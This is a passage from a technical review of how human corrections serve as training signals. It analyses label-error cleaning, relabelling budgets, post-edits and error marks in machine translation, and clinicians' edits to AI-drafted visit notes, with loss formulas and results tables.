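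The best strategies in the table add the written definition of each intent as extra training text. People wrote these definitions, and they give the model new information, so these strategies are not label cleaning either. When Xu and colleagues combined definitions with the human corrections of suspect examples, the score was 78.36. They compare this with 73.82 for definitions added to the uncorrected data without variations. If the two runs differed only in the corrections, the human work raised the score by 4.5 points.

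The comparison between people and models is confounded because their examples were chosen differently. The 2,000 suspected label errors chosen for human review were the examples with the highest entropy, which measures how unsure the model is and ignores the given label. If a model is confident that a question is about couriers but the label is "refund", entropy is low even though the label is probably wrong. Automatic correction was applied to examples where several models agreed on a different label from the given one. There were more than 2,000 such examples, and sending those to the annotators would have been a fairer test of what people can add.

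The budget was also small for the amount of noise. A third of the training labels and a fifth of the validation labels were wrong, about 3,700 errors in total. Annotators who are right 92 percent of the time would reduce the errors in a random 2,000 examples from about 620 to 160, which would lower the error rate of the whole dataset only from 31 to 27 percent. Xu and colleagues did not try relabelling all 12,000 examples, which would have cost about $720 at the same price per label and left an error rate of roughly 8 percent.

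Guo's 8.4-point gain was much larger than DataCLUE's partly because Guo's labellers reviewed every disputed text, whereas DataCLUE's 2,000 reviews could have reached only about half of its errors even with perfect selection. Guo's labellers also corrected the test set by the same rule, which may have inflated the gain. A higher noise rate is unlikely to explain the difference, because DataCLUE probably had more wrong labels.

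The comparison also depends on the kind of error. Many of DataCLUE's errors were random, so they contradicted the labels of similar questions and were comparatively easy for a model to detect. DataCLUE therefore provides little evidence about the consistent human mistakes that a disagreement rule misses, which are the errors where human reviewers are hardest to replace.

### Label errors in public test sets

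The labels in the test set affect whether cleaning appears to work, and they contain errors too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag suspect labels in ten public datasets of images, text and audio. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged example that the team selected. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it.

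On average, 51 percent of the flagged labels and at least 3.3 percent of all labels were wrong. The share of all labels that were wrong ranged from 0.15 percent in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1 percent in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. It was 5.8 percent in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Confident learning missed many label errors in ImageNet. Experts reviewed 1,934 photographs and found problems with 41.4 percent of the labels it had flagged and 16.0 percent of those it had not. Because the method flags only about a tenth of the images, this suggests a total error rate of nearly 20 percent. Few of the missed errors were simple mix-ups. Only 3.2 percent of the unflagged photographs clearly belonged to the alternative class the model proposed, while 9.1 percent fitted both classes. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with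 5 seconds for the crowdworkers.

Correcting ImageNet's labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 published models, but the ranking reversed on the images whose labels people had corrected. On these images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first place under the old labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the systematic errors in the labels more closely, or that developers have tuned newer designs to the benchmark.

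Part of the reversal comes from how the subset is defined. A model that predicts the old, wrong label for an image cannot also match the corrected label, so a high score on one set of labels limits the score on the other. The subset also includes only images for which people agreed with the alternative label a ResNet-50 suggested, which favours models that resemble it. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to second.

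Northcutt and colleagues tested how many label errors it takes to change which model scores better. They removed correctly labelled images from the test set to raise the share of originally mislabelled ones. On corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 once that share reached about 9 percent, compared with 2.9 percent in the real test set. Many company datasets are probably noisier than that. Northcutt and colleagues therefore recommend spending enough of the annotation budget on the test set, even if that means lower-quality training labels.

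Uncorrected test labels can also hide the benefit of cleaning. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) tried to improve a model that predicts which apps Google will remove for breaking its rules. The labels for the 870,514 apps record only whether an app disappeared from the store. Some developers withdraw their own apps, and some spam apps stay up because nobody has caught them yet. The team ran three detectors of label errors and dropped the flagged apps. No version did better than the original model, and the score got worse as they dropped more apps.

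The apps that the detectors flagged did differ from the rest, though. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues trained a model only on apps that all three detectors had flagged and measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen removed app above a randomly chosen stable one. The AUC was 0.25, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the usual relationship between an app's features and its label was reversed among the flagged apps. Flagged apps were also less than half as common as expected among the removals that two security tools most firmly supported. But the test set kept the store's original record, so a model that became better at predicting rule-breaking could score worse on it. The result therefore does not settle whether cleaning helped the model predict rule-breaking.

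### Human labels only where two models disagree

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) combine human and automatic labelling from the start in *Human-Corrected Labels Learning*, published in the 2026 proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference. Two vision-language models, which process both images and text, each label every image in a dataset. If the two labels match, that label is kept; otherwise, a person supplies the right one. By default, the models are CLIP, which matches images with short descriptions, and Qwen2.5-VL, which answers questions about images.

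The classifier is a single trainable layer on top of CLIP's image features, which stay fixed. Let $D_H$ be the images with a human label and $D_V$ those on which the two models agree. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D_H|}\sum_{x_j \in D_H} \ell\big(f(x_j), y_j\big) + \frac{1}{|D_V|}\sum_{x_j \in D_V}\sum_i \hat{P}(i \mid x_j)\,\ell\big(f(x_j), i\big).$$

The first part is ordinary training on the human labels, which the method assumes to be correct. In the second part, $\hat{P}(i \mid x_j)$ is an estimate of the probability that image $x_j$ belongs to class $i$. The classifier therefore learns from a spread of probabilities instead of a single label that may be wrong. Li and colleagues calculate it as

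$$\hat{P} = \lambda P_{\text{CLIP}} + (1-\lambda)P_{\text{model}},$$

a mixture of CLIP's probabilities and those of the classifier in training. They normally set $\lambda = 1$, which leaves only CLIP's. Mixing in the classifier's own predictions lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets they tried and helped slightly on the third.

Tests of the method used six datasets: three of everyday objects (CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Caltech-101), one of food, one of satellite images (EuroSAT) and one of textures (DTD). The second column below is derived from the rate at which the two models agreed. The others give test accuracy in percent.

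| Dataset | Images needing a person | CLIP without training | Human-labelled images only | Li and colleagues' method | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 56% | 73.9 | 74.0 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64% | 72.3 | 72.5 | 79.9 | 81.1 |
| Caltech-101 | 36% | 88.5 | 57.5 | 94.7 | 95.8 |
| Food-101 | 51% | 88.2 | 73.9 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| EuroSAT | 74% | 47.4 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
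| DTD | 52% | 52.0 | 60.9 | 70.8 | 76.0 |

On five of the six datasets, the method came within 1.3 points of training on every true label. It also beat two methods that learn from a set of candidate labels for each image, DIRK and PaPi, which reached 77.3 and 79.7 percent on CIFAR-100. But Li and colleagues' method had an advantage in this comparison. When the vision-language models disagreed, it received the human label marked as such, whereas DIRK and PaPi received that label unmarked among the two models' predictions.

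The saving in human work is modest, since people still label between 36 and 74 percent of the images. On EuroSAT, where the two models agree on only a quarter of the images, the human labels account for practically all of the result. These human labels appear to be perfect. On CIFAR-100, the models agree on 44.0 percent of images and are right on 93.0 percent of those. If every human label is correct, the combined labels should be 96.9 percent accurate, which is exactly the reported figure. Real annotators would make mistakes, particularly on images where the two models disagree.

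The most important missing comparison is with the same number of human labels on randomly chosen images. The method uses about 28,000 human labels on CIFAR-100, or 280 per class. A single layer trained on CLIP's features might do nearly as well with labels for 28,000 random images. The comparison with a classifier trained only on the human-labelled images doesn't answer this, because the models disagree on all of those images. On Caltech-101, that classifier scored 31 points below CLIP used without further training, probably because it had seen too few typical examples of some classes.

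Another experiment suggests that many of the human labels were unnecessary. Li and colleagues added a third model, LLaVA, and used human labels only when all three models gave different answers. On CIFAR-100, the share of images needing a human label fell from 56 to 33 percent and accuracy stayed at 82.4 percent. On textures, the share fell from 52 to 37 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. But on Caltech-101, a smaller reduction, from 36 to 29 percent, lowered accuracy from 94.7 to 74.2 percent. Two models can agree on a wrong answer, and under a majority vote no person then checks the image.

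In this method, a human correction is similar to an original label. The models' guesses determine which images a person labels, but the classifier never learns from the guesses that the person rejected. Any advantage over ordinary human labels must therefore come from the choice of images to label.

### Comparisons on equal budgets

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare human relabelling, pruning and noise-tolerant training at equal cost. The closest, *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Forhad and Shi, 2026), examines whether a fixed annotation budget should go entirely to new labels or partly to checking old ones. It uses active learning, in which the model repeatedly chooses the next examples to label, with a simulated annotator who makes mistakes. Active learning is sensitive to wrong labels because it concentrates on the examples that influence the model most.

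In one test on handwritten digits, the annotator confused similar pairs such as 1 and 7. Using the whole labelling budget on new labels gave 70.1 percent accuracy after 50 rounds. Using part of it to relabel suspect examples gave 84.9 percent, although the model then had fewer labelled examples. Relabelling random examples gave 74.2 percent. But when the errors were random, at a rate of 10 percent, all the relabelling strategies performed about equally well.

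Simple arithmetic explains why selection matters so much. Suppose an annotator is wrong with probability $\alpha$ and relabels $n$ examples, of which a fraction $q$ have wrong labels. If the new answers replace the old ones, the expected number of errors falls by

$$(q - \alpha)\,n.$$

When the same annotator relabels a random sample, $q$ equals $\alpha$ and the expected benefit is zero, because the new mistakes cancel out the corrections. Relabelling reduces the number of errors only if the selected labels are wrong more often than the annotator is, or if a more careful person does the relabelling. The formula also assumes that each new answer is independent of the last. An annotator who mislabels a tumour because they believe it is another kind will probably do so again, in which case having the same person relabel it achieves nothing.

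The quality of the detector therefore determines how many wrong labels a relabelling budget can correct. Pickler and colleagues compared detectors by letting each flag as many examples as there were errors and measuring the share of errors it missed. No detector was best in every case, but the most reliable one averaged the model's predicted probabilities over all of training, then compared the given label's score with the highest score among the other labels. It used predictions on the training data. Out-of-sample predictions, which confident learning requires, gave no consistent advantage. Averaging probably helps because it includes predictions from early in training, before the model has memorised the wrong labels.

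When labels are scarce, detectors based on deep networks often cannot learn enough to recognise a wrong label. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) proposes a simpler check for such cases. The check trains several linear classifiers on features from an existing model and flags a label if fewer than half of them predict it.

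## Translators who correct or mark machine translations

Most labels in the previous two cases had one right answer, but a sentence has many good translations. A translator who post-edits a machine's draft usually produces one close to that draft. Companies pay for this work because they need the finished text. They typically publish the edited version and discard the draft, as Berger, Exel and colleagues note in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024), and later training treats the edited version as an ordinary reference translation.

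### Systems that learned from each edit

Before neural networks became standard, translation systems combined phrases from large tables of past translations. *Learning from Post-Editing* (Denkowski, Dyer and Lavie, 2014) updated such a system after every sentence a translator corrected. The system first adjusted the weight of each of its components, then added the new phrase pairs to its tables, and finally added the corrected text to its model of fluent writing. *Continuous Learning from Human Post-Edits for Neural Machine Translation* (Turchi, Negri and colleagues, 2017) similarly fine-tuned a neural system step by step as translators' corrections came in.

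Most of this work used existing translations in place of a human editor's corrections. In *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (Karimova, Simianer and Riezler, 2017), 29 translation students edited German machine translations of English patent abstracts. Two students edited each text, one using drafts from a fixed system and the other using drafts from a system that learned after every sentence. Learning lowered the students' edit rate, roughly the number of changes per 100 words, from 35.5 to 30.5. It also saved 12 of about 73 keystrokes and clicks, but had no clear effect on editing time.

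The edit rate fell by only one point, from 56.3 to 55.3, when measured against the professional translations in the granted patents. The two measures differ because editors keep acceptable wording even when they would not have chosen it.

### Correcting words or only marking them

Kreutzer and colleagues asked whether translators need to write corrections or can just mark the wrong words. They recruited ten native German speakers, eight of them students of translation or interpreting and two of computational linguistics. Each person worked on 300 sentences from TED talks that a neural system had translated from English. They corrected 100 sentences, marked the errors in another 100, and chose between the two methods for each of the last 100. The first two sets became training data and the third the test set.

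Kreutzer and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the corrections. For the marked sentences, they used the token-weighted loss with the draft as the target, $-\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{old},t} \mid x,\, y_{\text{old},<t})$, and tried two sets of weights. The first gives marked words 0 and all others 1, so the errors add nothing to the loss. The second gives marked words −0.5 and all others 0.5, so training makes the errors less likely. Researchers have also applied this second idea to words that clinicians delete from summaries.

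One source sentence was "It was a thick forest", which the system translated as "Es war ein dicker Wald". German uses "dicht" for a thick forest, not "dick". Suppose the model gives "dicker" a probability of 0.5 and each of the other four words 0.8, and an annotator marks "dicker". If marked words have a weight of 0 and the others 1, the loss is $-4\ln 0.8 \approx 0.89$, and "dicker" contributes nothing to it. With weights of −0.5 and 0.5, the loss is $-0.5 \times 4\ln 0.8 + 0.5\ln 0.5 \approx 0.10$. If training then halves the probability of "dicker", the second loss drops to −0.25, while the first doesn't change. Neither loss gives the model the right word, as a correction to "dichter" would. The probability taken from "dicker" goes to other words the model considers likely, which may not include "dichter".

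Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one. The estimated difference was 42 seconds per sentence in a statistical model that accounted for differences between annotators, talks and sentence lengths. Correcting also took 0.6 clicks and keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marking. Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that marking needs "several orders of magnitude" less effort, but this overstates their results, which show differences of about 5 times in time and 20 times in clicks and keystrokes.

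Marking was faster but less consistent. Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement between different annotators was 0.542 for correcting and 0.201 for marking. When the same person was given the same sentences again, agreement was 0.82 for correcting and 0.52 for marking. These figures are based only on the share of words each annotator changed or marked in a sentence, so two people who marked entirely different words could still count as agreeing.

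The annotators also changed more than twice as many words in correction mode as they marked in marking mode. They left 273 of about 1,040 sentences unmarked, but only 3 unedited. Some of the difference is over-editing, meaning changes to text that was already accurate and fluent. The annotator who fixed the forest sentence also replaced "Es war" ("it was") with the wordier "Es handelte sich um", which the English did not require. Fine-tuning on that edit teaches the model the unnecessary change along with the necessary one. The difference is also partly due to annotators having no way to mark a missing word or a wrong word order.

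Editors do not always over-edit. Berger, Exel and colleagues found that, in two public collections of post-edits, editors had left 57 percent of the Russian drafts unchanged, but only 6 percent of the German ones. The Russian drafts came from Microsoft's production system and were about Microsoft software, so many may have needed no changes.

### What the model learned from each signal

Kreutzer and colleagues scored every model against independent reference translations. They used BLEU and METEOR, which measure overlap with the reference (higher is better), and TER, which measures the rate of edits needed to match it (lower is better).

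| Training signal | BLEU | METEOR | TER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.9 | 42.7 | 58.6 |
| All corrections | 24.6 | 44.7 | 57.4 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 44.2 | 57.9 |
| Marks, weights 0 and 1 | 24.4 | 44.0 | 57.5 |
| Marks, weights −0.5 and 0.5 | 24.6 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Random marks | 24.1 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| One weight per sentence, from corrections | 24.6 | 44.7 | 57.4 |
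| One weight per sentence, from marks | 24.5 | 43.8 | 57.6 |

Translators take about as long to produce a fifth of the corrections as the full set of marks, so the third and fifth rows compare the two methods at equal annotation time. The model trained on marks did better on BLEU and TER and tied on METEOR. When Kreutzer and colleagues varied the amount of data, marks were more efficient from about five and a half hours of annotation onward. The differences are small, and even the best models gained only 0.7 BLEU points.

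The random marks are a harsh control because they penalised half of all words, most of them presumably correct, whereas people marked far fewer. The table doesn't include the fairer control of training on the drafts with no marks, which would show how much the model gains just from more exposure to TED talks.

The most surprising result is that a model trained with a single weight per sentence, based on how much of the sentence the translator had changed, matched the one trained on full corrections on all three measures. If the weighted model trained on the drafts, as the description suggests, then the words the translators wrote made no measurable difference on these metrics.

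Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that the metrics undervalue corrections, because a model that learns over-edited wording produces translations that match the references less closely but are no worse. They therefore had three bilingual raters compare 120 translations from each model with those of the original system. When the translations differed, the raters preferred the model trained on corrections in 49.1 percent of cases and the original in 34.7 percent. For the model trained on marks, the figures were 43.0 and 36.4 percent. With so few sentences, the six-point lead of corrections over marks could be due to chance.

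### How a post-edit differs from a fresh translation

A mistake in the draft can survive into the edited version, especially when the sentence reads well and has more obvious faults elsewhere. Kreutzer and colleagues call this the "telephone game" effect. In one talk, the system changed the name of a program from "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the editor kept the wrong name. In another sentence, "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", the system attached "today" to "look". The editor followed that reading and wrote that the speaker studies the seas' chemistry daily, while the reference translation refers to the chemistry of today's seas. Berzak and colleagues observed the same kind of anchoring when students corrected a parser's output.

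Editors also saw neither the video nor the full transcript, so they left the masculine form for a speaker who calls herself a nomadic artist, where the reference has the feminine. The reference isn't always better, though. For the forest sentence, it says that there was thick forest on the island, but the English sentence mentions no island and the post-edit doesn't add one. A model trained on such references may learn to add facts that its input doesn't contain.

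Finally, post-edits stay close to the machine's wording. In the Hindi post-edits that Dhaipule and colleagues studied, for example, editors often used a formal Hindi word for "enter", although the company's current style guide asks for the English word in Hindi script.

### Post-edits compared with references

Kreutzer and colleagues' results table doesn't include a model trained on the original reference translations of the same sentences, so the study compares corrections with marks but not with original labels. Training one would have required no extra annotation, because the talks came from a collection that already included German translations.

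*Towards a Better Understanding of Statistical Post-Edition Usefulness* (Potet, Besacier and colleagues, 2012) compared human post-edits with professional reference translations as training data for an automatic post-editor, a second system that repairs the first one's output. Training on post-edits gave slightly better translations. However, the task favours post-edits, because a repair system has to learn which parts of a draft to leave alone, and a reference written from scratch differs from the draft even where the draft was fine.

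Denkowski and colleagues had both independent reference translations and post-edits for the same 1,832 English news sentences, along with an earlier system's Spanish drafts. They tuned their systems on half the sentences and tested them on the other half. With independent references, their adaptive system improved on a fixed one by 0.6 BLEU points, from 23.3 to 23.9. With post-edits, it improved by 1.3 points, from 43.0 to 44.3. They take this as strong evidence that the adaptive system would do better in real post-editing.

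But each version was scored against its own kind of reference text, so the two gains are on different scales. A system's output overlaps more with text that began as a similar system's draft. Relative to the starting scores, the gains are nearly the same, at 2.6 and 3.0 percent. Scoring both versions against the same independent references would have made the comparison much more informative.

No study of neural translation appears to have trained one copy of a model on post-edits and another on independent translations of the same sentences, then tested both copies on neutral references. Denkowski and colleagues cite considerable evidence that translators are faster and more accurate when post-editing than when translating from scratch, so a fixed budget would probably buy more post-edits than fresh translations.

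### Professional error marks on other systems' translations

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) pays professional translators to mark errors in competing systems' output and rate their severity. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) used these marks as training data to improve a model with 602 million parameters, using a method they call Training with Annotations. They had about ten translations for each of roughly 3,000 source texts per language pair.

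Their loss for a marked stretch of words, or span, is

$$-|w|\,\log(1 - p_{\text{span}}),$$

where $p_{\text{span}}$ is the product of the probabilities of the span's tokens. The weight $|w|$ is 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. Penalising the span as a whole lets the model find the token at fault. If the wrong word "disguise" consists of the tokens "dis" and "guise", making "dis" unlikely is enough, and "guise" can remain the natural continuation of "dis".

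This penalty also weakens as an error becomes less likely, unlike Kreutzer and colleagues' negative weight. With a weight of −0.5, halving the probability of a wrong word always lowers the loss by 0.35, so training can keep lowering the loss by making the word even less likely. For a one-token span with $|w| = 1$, halving the probability from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers Zhang and colleagues' loss by 0.41, but halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers it by only 0.01. They also tested a penalty of the older, negative-weight form, and it did clearly worse in both language pairs.

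In a marked translation, words before the first error count as ordinary targets. Correct words after it get a weight of zero, because they continue a text that the model should not have produced. Corrections don't have this disadvantage, because once a translator has repaired an error, the rest of the sentence follows from a correct beginning and is usable.

The table gives scores from two automatic metrics that learned to imitate human quality ratings. Lower is better for MetricX and higher for COMET.

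| Training data and method | English–German MetricX | English–German COMET | Chinese–English MetricX | Chinese–English COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 4.203 | 0.429 | 4.938 | 0.066 |
| Translations, fine-tuning | 3.573 | 0.481 | 4.253 | 0.255 |
| Translations, Training with Annotations | 2.944 | 0.507 | 4.091 | 0.277 |
| Translations and references, fine-tuning | 3.159 | 0.491 | 4.094 | 0.271 |
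| References and error-free translations, fine-tuning | 2.950 | 0.499 | 4.004 | 0.289 |
| Translations and references, Training with Annotations | 2.882 | 0.513 | 3.965 | 0.290 |

No model was trained on the references alone, so the nearest baseline is the model fine-tuned on the references and the translations with no marked errors. For German, the model trained on marked translations without references scored about the same as this baseline on MetricX and slightly better on COMET. For Chinese, it scored slightly worse on both. Training on the marked translations and the references together gave the best scores in the table, but the margin over the baseline was tiny for Chinese.

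For German, half of the MetricX improvement over the starting model came from copying the other systems' translations, errors included. Leaving the marked words out of the loss added a little, and penalising them added somewhat more. Ignoring everything after the first error added about 30 percent of the total, the largest share after copying. For Chinese, that last step had no effect on MetricX and slightly lowered COMET, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the languages differ. MetricX might favour a model trained on the WMT marks, because it was trained on them too. The German COMET scores rise in the same order, although COMET was not trained on those marks.

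When Zhang and colleagues trained a model using DPO with the reference as the preferred text and another system's translation as the rejected one, its German MetricX score worsened from 4.2 to between 5.5 and 6.3. This fits D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' finding that DPO works poorly on pairs of independently written texts. Training on pairs of machine translations with different error scores improved the score to about 3.8, but neither kind of pair was an edit pair.

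Error marks can also be given to a model as input. In *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations*, Ki and Carpuat (2024) fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2 to rewrite a draft given a list of its errors. On English–German, this raised the drafts' BLEU score from 45 to 56, compared with 52 for a model given only a general request to improve the text. Such a model needs error marks for every new draft, and the software of the time was a poor substitute for translators in producing them. In a sample of 200 English–German drafts, an automatic detector's error spans matched the human ones in only 33.

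### Language models that translate

Large language models can be trained on post-edits in the same ways, and several studies since 2024 help separate the value of the edited text from that of the draft. Berger, Exel and colleagues fine-tuned Tower-Base, an open multilingual model, on 7,000 English–German post-edits and 9,290 English–Russian ones. Fine-tuning on the edited versions also made the faulty drafts more likely, although the drafts were not in the fine-tuning data, because the two texts share so many words. For Russian, the likelihood of the drafts rose even more than that of the edited versions.

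Keeping the drafts allowed Berger and colleagues to add a second stage of training on edit pairs. They used a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two texts instead of an ever wider one, and combined it with further fine-tuning on the edited versions. The first stage of fine-tuning raised the German score on XCOMET, another learned metric, from 94.3 to 95.6, and the second stage raised it to 95.9. The Russian score rose from 85.5 to 95.3 and then to 95.9. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on the edited text, especially for Russian, where the original model often translated its instructions instead of the sentence. The gain from the pairs was small but statistically significant. Even after both stages, the German model still gave the draft a higher probability than the edited version in about 31 percent of test pairs.

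Post-edits are particularly informative when several translations are valid but only one suits the context. The software company SAP's dictionary lists 27 German equivalents for "transfer", depending on whether goods, data or a phone call is being transferred. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) collected 123,518 cases in which an editor replaced one valid dictionary term with another. A 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-Base chose the editor's term 36.1 percent of the time before training and 53.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the edited translations. GPT-4.1 chose it 43.5 percent of the time without fine-tuning, and 37.1 percent when it also received the dictionary's options.

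The fine-tuned model still repeated the draft's exact mistake in 34.4 percent of cases, so the team added losses that focus on the terms and contrast the right term with the wrong one. The best combination reached 56.3 percent. But fine-tuning on the term tokens alone, with no draft in the loss, reached 56.1 percent, with a small drop in overall quality. The drafts were mainly useful before training, for identifying which sentences and words had caused trouble.

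Old post-edits are harder to use, because a newer model may already translate better than the editors did. Plain fine-tuning and DPO barely helped on the Hindi data, so Dhaipule and colleagues designed a loss that uses each edit as a hint about direction instead of a target:

$$\sigma\big(r(y_{\text{new}})\big) - \sigma\big(r(y_{\text{new}}) - r(y_{\text{old}})\big) + \lambda \max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}\right).$$

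Here $r(y)$ measures how much more likely a text has become since training began, with an added term that tracks how far the model's predictions have shifted at each token. The first two parts tend to make both the draft and the edited version less likely, especially the draft. The third part adds a penalty whenever $y_b$, the model's own translation from before this training, becomes less likely, which protects what the model already does well.

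None of these components alone changed the share of translations that passed every quality check by more than 0.6 points. The downward push and the protection of $y_b$ together added 7.4 points, and the token-level term brought the gain to 14.9. On Turkish, where the starting model was stronger and the edits were unfiltered, the full method added 4.6 points. On Hindi, style and fluency improved, but the share of translations that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points according to the judge model and by 3.5 according to professional translators. Dhaipule and colleagues recommend ordinary imitation when the post-edits are better than the model's output in every respect.

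The AI company Cohere has a stronger language model edit drafts for its translation model because it considers human post-edits scarce and hard to collect at scale, as *North Small Translate* (2026) describes. An automatic metric scores each draft and its edited version without a reference translation, and Cohere keeps the pair only if the edit improved the score. The pairs provide better training targets and teach the model to repair drafts when it is in use. The same filter could remove human post-edits that made a good draft worse, if the metric can recognise a good draft.

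## Clinicians' edits to notes of patient visits

Clinicians who use AI to draft their notes correct the drafts as part of their normal work, because a note has to be right before it goes into the patient's record, whereas the translators in Kreutzer and colleagues' study corrected sentences that researchers had chosen. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, trained small language models on clinicians' edits with a loss that uses both the draft and the edited version. They also treated notes that people had written from scratch as if they were edits of the model's drafts, so the paper is unusually relevant to comparing corrections with original labels.

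### Two sets of notes

The edits came from Abridge, a company whose software records a patient's visit and drafts the note. Its first dataset contains 63,000 conversations between doctors and patients, averaging nine minutes each. People transcribed them and wrote notes in the standard SOAP format (subjective, objective, assessment and plan). A model trained on this data summarises one short excerpt at a time. Most entries are brief, with about four words for the reason for the visit and about 29 for the doctor's assessment.

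The second dataset contains 215 longer conversations from 10 physicians. Speech-recognition software transcribed the conversations, and the model drafted notes from the transcripts. Doctors and scribes (assistants who write up notes) then corrected the drafts as part of their normal work, with no instructions on how to edit. For training, Yao and colleagues took ten notes from each of seven physicians, which gave 1,279 triplets of excerpt, draft and edited version. The other 145 notes provided 2,915 triplets for evaluation and testing.

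In one excerpt, the doctor asks about further chest pain and the patient answers, "Not really. No." The draft reads "chest pain", and the editor changes it to "Denies chest pain."

### What the loss does to each word

The training has three aims: to make words that the editor removed less likely, to reinforce the words the editor kept, and to make the added words more likely. The software didn't log keystrokes, so Yao and colleagues reconstruct each edit by sequence alignment, using the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, a 1970 method for comparing proteins. The algorithm inserts gaps into the two sequences and picks the arrangement with the best total score, in which matches count in favour and mismatches and gaps count against. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* illustrates this with the following pair:

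| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | patient | – | – | – | takes | one | aspirin | daily |
| Edited version | patient | doesn't | want | to | take | – | aspirin | – |
| Change | kept | added | added | added | replaced | removed | kept | removed |

For removed and replaced words, the method uses the unlikelihood loss, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced to stop language models from repeating themselves. For a token with probability $p$, it replaces the ordinary loss of $-\log p$ with $-\log(1-p)$, the form that Zhang and colleagues' penalty takes for a one-token error. A loss that meets all three aims, with every weight set to 1, is

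$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in \text{removed}} \log(1-p_t)\; - \sum_{t \in \text{kept}} \log p_t\; - \sum_{t \in \text{edited}} \log p_t .$$

The first two sums run over the draft and the third over the whole edited version. Each $p_t$ is the token's probability given the excerpt and the words before it in the same text. In the example, the loss makes "takes", "one" and "daily" less likely and "doesn't want to take" more likely. It also makes "Patient" and "aspirin" more likely in both texts.

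The draft is most informative at the first word where it differs from the edited version, because the preceding text is the same in both. Suppose the draft has "takes" after "patient" and the edited version has "doesn't", and the model gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.05. Fine-tuning on the edited version alone already makes "takes" less likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1. By Welleck and colleagues' gradient formula, adding the penalty doubles the downward push on the model's raw score for "takes", from 0.6 to 1.2, but barely changes the upward push on "doesn't", from 0.95 to about 1.03.

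Later words give a less clear signal. The loss penalises "one" after "patient takes", but the edited version doesn't show what should follow those words. The loss then reinforces "aspirin" after "patient takes one", even though it has just made that beginning less likely. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by ignoring correct words after the first error.

A more serious weakness is that the penalty has no effect when an edit only adds words. When "chest pain" becomes "Denies chest pain.", the editor removes nothing, so the whole draft counts as kept. The loss then trains the model to start the note with "chest" as well as with "Denies". All three example edits that Yao and colleagues print are additions of this kind.

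### A conflict in the printed equation

The equation Yao and colleagues print for the edited version differs from the loss above. It applies $-\log(1-p)$ to the changed tokens, which would make "doesn't want to take" less likely, the opposite of the third aim. Their appendix also gives the removed tokens a weight of −1, which would reverse the effect of the unlikelihood loss and train the model to produce the removed words more often.

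These are probably misprints. Elsewhere, Yao and colleagues say the method combines ordinary likelihood training on the edited version with unlikelihood training on the draft. A later paper by Mishra, Yao and colleagues, *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), prints the ordinary loss for added tokens, but its sign for removed tokens looks reversed. Anyone reimplementing the method should follow the stated aims and check the sign of each term.

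### Gains on edited notes and losses on older ones

The main experiments used T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters. The table compares ways of continuing its training. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with the reference, and UMLS-F1 measures how many medical concepts they share. The first two score columns use edited notes as references, and the last two use notes written from scratch.

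| Further training on | Edited notes, ROUGE-1 | Edited notes, UMLS-F1 | Older notes, ROUGE-1 | Older notes, UMLS-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 36.07 | 48.97 |
| Edited versions | 57.77 | 61.02 | 34.27 | 46.45 |
| Drafts, with removed words penalised | 57.57 | 61.09 | 34.47 | 46.64 |
| Edited versions and drafts | 58.39 | 62.13 | 34.79 | 47.06 |
| Edited versions, plus older notes | 59.57 | 62.52 | 35.55 | 48.25 |
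| Edited versions and drafts, plus older notes and drafts | 60.43 | 63.44 | 36.26 | 48.69 |

Using the draft as well as the edited version raised ROUGE-1 by 0.62 points. Yao and colleagues call this improvement significant, but the two results have 95 percent confidence intervals of ±0.28 and ±0.57, based on five random samples of training data. If the results are independent, the interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 1.3 points, so the gain is of borderline statistical significance.

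The model trained only on drafts did about as well as the one trained only on edited versions. Its training data marked the words the editors had removed but did not include the words they had added. Kreutzer and colleagues got a similar result with marked translations. This study lacks the same control, a model trained on the unmarked drafts.

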